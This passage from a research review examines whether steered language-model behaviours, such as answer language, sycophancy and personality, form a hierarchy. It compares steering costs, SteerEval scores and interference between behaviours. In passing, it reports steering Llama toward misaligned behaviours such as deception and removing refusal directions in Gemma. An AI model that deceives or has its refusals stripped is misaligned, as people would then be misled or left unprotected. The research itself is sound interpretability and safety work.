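The researchers looked for the largest reduction in toxic text that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered the average probability of the right answer on MMLU by at most 3%. In Gemma-3-4B, an earlier method called DSAS reduced toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding the researchers' gates to DSAS reduced them to 0.48%. In Qwen-3-1.7B, DSAS reduced the rate from 6.42% to 4.06%, and adding the gates reduced it to 2.32%.

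Perplexity still varied within this limit. In Gemma, it was 16.06 without steering, 15.76 with DSAS alone and 16.54 with the gates. When Fereidouni and colleagues compared the methods at equal toxicity, the gates gave equal or lower perplexity in both models. The gates also preserved much more of the MMLU score in Gemma but made little difference to it in Qwen. Their advantage in Gemma is therefore not just a result of weaker steering.

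### Comparing costs at equal effect

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, define a measure that could make such comparisons routine. They find the strength α* at which steering reaches a chosen fraction of its largest effect, such as half, and calculate

cost = capability without steering − capability at α*.

Making text more positive or negative in this way lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2 to 5 points on average in each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These figures somewhat understate the loss, because the researchers chose a smaller effect if the drop in accuracy reached 10 points. They used the measure to compare models stored at different numerical precisions, and nobody seems to have applied it to a wide range of steering methods.

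Even this measure can be misleading if the edit is barely applied during the capability test. Bhandari and Wade normally steered only the latest token, and MMLU scores stayed flat at every steering strength. Their version of MMLU read the answer from a single step, so they intervened only once per question. When they steered all tokens, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. A method that edits few tokens could therefore look selective on a multiple-choice test and still damage written reasoning.

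Comparisons at matched strength can also mislead near the point where the text collapses. When Bhandari and Wade steered the length of replies, the average drop in performance was 8 points if nearly all replies around the matched strength finished properly, but 53 points if at least 30% failed to do so on one side of that strength. The larger figure mostly reflects the collapse rather than the effect of making replies longer.

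Luo and colleagues, Fereidouni and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues came closest to comparing methods at an equal effect on behaviour. In all three comparisons, some methods harmed other abilities much less than others did, so a large part of the measured entanglement came from the methods. The size of that part is uncertain because it depends on both the baseline and the better method. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Fereidouni and colleagues tested sycophancy or the language of the answer, so their improvements may not carry over to those behaviours. The loss of 8.6 points on GSM8K that remained under SKOP could come from a representation that the behaviours share with mathematics, or from a method that is still too crude.

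## Whether behaviours form a general hierarchy

The strongest form of the hierarchy claim places every behaviour in a single order from surface to deep. Researchers can steer or remove a surface behaviour alone, but not a deep one, because other behaviours depend on it. For example, a model needs the ability to write Chinese to have a habit of answering in Chinese, so removing the ability would end the habit, but removing the habit could leave the ability intact. Depth here means how much else depends on a behaviour, not the network layer where researchers find it.

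No published work seems to state this order for language choice, first-person speech and sycophancy. The claim is a generalisation from separate experiments, and the place of first-person speech in it is a guess, because nobody has stopped a model from using "I" and measured what else changes. The closest is an online post, *a three layer model of llm psychology*, which describes a surface layer of almost reflexive responses to particular words or situations. Beneath that is a character layer, a statistical pattern that makes some kinds of response much more likely than others. In one example, Claude discusses a sensitive topic in formal, cautious language at first and more naturally once the context is clear. The post describes how models respond in conversation, so it is little evidence about what would happen if someone edited one layer and left the other alone.

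### Two graded schemes

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours in five categories, which they ordered from simple formatting to imitating a famous scientist. They built a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour and added it at layer 15. A language model then scored how clearly the replies showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. These are the average scores for the four categories above formatting, from less to more abstract, with scores for the same model when prompted:

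| Category | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Style and format cues, the least abstract category, gave mixed results. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters.

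Personas did not score higher than personality traits, as they would have if steering became steadily harder with abstraction. Bas and Novak instead propose that steering can change a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. This is plausible, but the comparison leaves out the unsteered model. Chat models are usually agreeable and conscientious without steering, so some of the 90.8 for personality may not be due to it. The paper's separate experiment on steering strength also conflicts with the proposal, since personas and style cues reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower.

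A benchmark called SteerEval has grades within each kind of behaviour as well as between kinds. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, wrote 72 concepts, divided equally between language features, sentiment and personality. Each domain has three levels: what to express, how to express it, and the exact wording. For personality, one example goes from autonomy, to presenting decisions as one's own choice, to using the word "self-authored". A language model scored replies from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of these scores, averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

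| Domain | Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language features | Difference-in-means vector | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Language features | Prompt | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Sentiment | Difference-in-means vector | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment | Prompt | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Personality | Difference-in-means vector | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Personality | Prompt | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

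The vectors worked about as well as prompts at the first two levels, except for sentiment, but failed almost completely on exact wording. The score for RePS, a trained edit, fell less sharply, from about 2.9 to 1.3. The most superficial targets were thus the hardest to steer, which agrees with the earlier finding that emojis and capital letters are harder to induce than personas.

Xu and colleagues suggest that personality lies at a higher level in a model than sentiment, and sentiment at a higher level than language features. Their scores give this little support. Averaged over the three levels, the vectors scored 1.97 for language features, 1.76 for sentiment and 1.98 for personality. At the first level, the unsteered models scored much lower for personality (about 0.5) than for language features (1.1) or sentiment (1.3), so steering changed personality the most, although it is supposedly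 the highest-level domain.

Both studies mainly measured how easily steering produces a behaviour, rather than whether the behaviour is separable. Bas and Novak found that steering damaged the replies. Average relevance was 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompting, and average coherence was 49, compared with about 88. But these averages combine all 50 behaviours, so we can't tell from them whether steering deeper behaviours does more damage. The instruction and fluency scores in SteerEval also apply only to the steered reply. Neither study steered one behaviour and measured another, or tested a capability such as mathematics.

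A behaviour can be easy to steer but hard to separate from others. Steering reliably changed how much initiative Gemma-3-4B took, but it also changed 36 other behaviours. A behaviour can also be hard to steer even when it is separable. Difference-in-means vectors rarely made a model write "self-authored", although models did so in fluent, relevant replies when prompted.

### Three predictions

If the hierarchy is general, behaviours should fall in the same order in every model family. If surface behaviours depend on deep ones but not the reverse, editing deep behaviours should disturb surface ones, while editing surface behaviours should mostly leave deep ones unchanged. And if more depends on deeper behaviours, editing them should damage capabilities more.

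Only the surface end of the hierarchy looks stable across model families. In the largest language study, steering could switch the language of answers in all seven models, and Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer praise mostly separately from agreement in both Qwen and Llama models. Among deeper behaviours, factual and opinion sycophancy were interchangeable in a Gemma model but partly separate in a Llama model. The survey by Ong and colleagues is also evidence against a general hierarchy. In each of their three models, some behaviours affected an unusually large number of others, as deep behaviours should, but these were not the same in each model.

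Some interference is mainly one-way. Cui and colleagues found that deleting weights shared by three languages impaired the model in all three, whereas deleting one language's weights mainly affected that language. Sharma and colleagues found that removing the plane for refusing deceptive requests in Gemma-2-9B strongly affected refusals of sexual content, but not the reverse.

Two-way interference is nevertheless common. The 52 steerable behaviours in Gemma-3-12B form 1,326 pairs, and in a strict hierarchy, at most one behaviour in each pair would affect the other. Ong and colleagues found 1,370 significant effects among these behaviours, so in some pairs each behaviour must have affected the other. In 95 pairs, the two effects had opposite signs. Such pairs made up at most 26% of two-way pairs in any of the models, so Gemma-3-12B must have had at least about 360 two-way pairs.

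Gemma-3-4B had only 952 significant effects among its 52 steerable behaviours. Most of its interacting pairs were one-way, as predicted, but chance would produce much the same result. Scattering 952 effects at random over the 2,652 possible ones would give about 610 one-way pairs and 170 two-way pairs. The same calculation from opposite-signed pairs puts the real number of two-way pairs between about 150 and 220. A one-way pair is also weak evidence because the missing effect may have been too small to detect.

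Results are mixed on how much changing a behaviour damages other abilities. Removing common sense did more damage than removing translation, as the hierarchy predicts. But deleting a few attention heads damaged maths with little effect on other abilities, while steering the answer's language, supposedly a surface habit, noticeably lowered a science score. Even for the same change in behaviour, the damage varied so much between methods that this variation could hide any pattern across behaviours.

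Nobody seems to have run a fair test of whether behaviours form a general hierarchy. Researchers would need to rank a set of behaviours in advance, then steer each one to the same fraction of its largest effect, as Bhandari and Wade did for sentiment. The test would use one model and the least harmful known method for each behaviour, and would compare the resulting losses in other abilities.

### Objections and replies

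Sycophancy does not fit well at a single level of a hierarchy, because the word covers several behaviours, some of which researchers can steer separately. A defender of the hierarchy could reply that researchers should rank each behaviour individually, with praise near the surface and agreement deeper.

This is a good reply, but the parts can be divided further. Sycophancy about facts can differ from sycophancy about opinions, and Jain and colleagues could distinguish warm, flattering and conflict-avoiding kinds. Researchers need to choose the divisions before they know which parts are separable. If they choose afterwards and call the separable parts "surface", the claim that surface parts are separable will be true by definition.

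The order may also reflect how easily researchers can write pairs of examples that differ only in the behaviour being steered. A sentence and its translation differ in little except language. It is much harder to write two passages that differ only in whether the writer understands someone else's beliefs, and any other differences would cause side effects. Braun (2026) found that steering was more reliable when the examples were consistent, which fits this explanation.

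The best reply is that a behaviour's depth in the hierarchy may itself make its examples untidy. If a model has no single direction for a behaviour, even perfect examples will give different directions. SteerEval provides some evidence that the quality of the examples has limited importance. Xu and colleagues kept the two answers in each pair as similar as possible, so the pairs for exact wording should have been especially clean, yet the vectors made from them failed. Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how far apart the two groups of examples were and how well steering worked.

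That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because distance matters mainly relative to the spread within each group. Bas and Novak also found that, for a vegan persona, vectors made from more examples could be useful at higher strengths. Some of the apparent order therefore probably comes from the examples. To find out how much, researchers could improve the examples for one behaviour and check whether its side effects shrink.

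Opposite-signed effects, such as those between thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty, create a different problem, because each behaviour affects the other and neither is clearly deeper. These effects were not unusually small, since their median size fell between the 34th and 46th percentiles of all significant effects, depending on the model. That makes it harder to justify ignoring effects in the wrong direction and ordering behaviours only by which has more influence.

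For each refusal topic, Sharma and colleagues subtracted the effects it received from the effects it had on other topics. The resulting ranking is a useful description, but the same subtraction would also produce a ranking from a table of random numbers. A ranking supports the hierarchy only if it predicts effects that the researchers did not use to make it.

Even within one model, a behaviour's place in the hierarchy can change with the layer and the steering strength. In the three larger models that Sharma and colleagues tested, cross-effects were weak in early layers and rose sharply in the middle and late ones, so the same behaviour could look isolated at one layer and entangled at another. Steering strength also affects how easily a behaviour can be steered. Most of the behaviours that Bas and Novak tested peaked at low or moderate strengths, but a few, mostly to do with formatting,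 benefited from stronger steering. Yang and colleagues found that intended effects and side effects generally grew together as strength increased. A behaviour will therefore tend to look more entangled than others if a researcher steers it more strongly.

Steerability also depends on the direction of steering. In Mistral-7B, Gurgurov and colleagues combined constant-strength vectors for a language and another behaviour. Steering towards step-by-step reasoning scored an average of 77.9 out of 100 across nine languages, while steering towards answers without reasoning scored 20.9. Prompting showed a similar but smaller gap (98.3 against 60.9), so answering without reasoning may just be harder. Scores for step-by-step reasoning also ranged from 96.0 in Spanish to 27.1 in Japanese. This much variation by direction and language makes it hard to give a behaviour a single place in a hierarchy.

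A defender could reasonably reply that each behaviour has a true place in the hierarchy, which researchers could find by steering each behaviour at its best layer and comparing behaviours at equal effect. Existing surveys don't make this comparison. Ong and colleagues steered each behaviour as strongly as they could while the text stayed coherent, so they applied the most disruptive vectors at the lowest strengths. Across behaviours, maximum strength had a correlation of −0.62 to −0.68 with total side effects per unit of strength. A ranking per unit of strength could therefore differ a lot from a ranking over each behaviour's full usable range. A developer couldn't use either ranking to find the side effects at the strength that produces the change they want.

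Behaviours called "surface" may also be little more than the ones that are easy to measure. An edit is easier to refine when its success is easy to check, and checking for Chinese text is much easier than checking for sycophancy. Measurements can also miss the harm an edit does, as MMLU did when Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token.

SteerEval partly answers this, because the vectors failed even on its exact-wording targets, which are the easiest to check. Being easy to measure evidently doesn't make a behaviour easy to steer, but it could still make a behaviour look more separable than it is, which SteerEval did not test. The claim needs a definition of depth that doesn't rely on steering results. For example, researchers could rank behaviours by how easily a sentence of context overrides them, which is close to the idea in the three-layer post. They could then check whether steering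 the most easily overridden behaviours has the fewest side effects.

### A partial order for each model

A more modest claim is that each model has its own *partial order*, in which some pairs are ranked and others are not. For example, French and Chinese might both depend on weights they share, without either language depending on the other. Another model might have different dependencies.

Researchers could work out the relation between two behaviours or capabilities, A and B, with the same logic that neuropsychologists apply to injuries:

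| Edit that mainly changes A | Edit that mainly changes B | Relation | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | Separate | Maths and general tests in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Found | Not found | A may depend on B | Claims to have a mind (A) and theory of mind (B) in small Llama and Gemma models |
| Not found | Not found | Entangled so far | Factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B |

An edit that hasn't been found may still exist. Nobody seems to have searched hard for one that damages theory of mind but leaves a model's claims about itself intact, so the second example may reflect a lack of effort rather than a dependency. With better methods, researchers will probably find some of the missing edits and so rule out some apparent dependencies.

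A partial order can accommodate the differences between Gemma and Llama, which a general ranking cannot, but two-way effects are still a problem. If two behaviours affect each other, neither comes first and they have to share a rank. With at least 360 two-way pairs among the 52 steerable behaviours in Gemma-3-12B, each behaviour would share a rank with about 14 others on average. Chains of such pairs would probably join nearly all the behaviours into a single group, so the order would separate very few of them.

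Some order might reappear if researchers ignored small effects. Only 23% of the significant side effects in Gemma-3-12B were larger than half a point, so a developer who accepted changes of that size would have far fewer links to consider. But the order would then depend on the developer's tolerance as well as the model. Someone who accepted a change of half a point in humour, but almost none in refusal, would need a different threshold for each.
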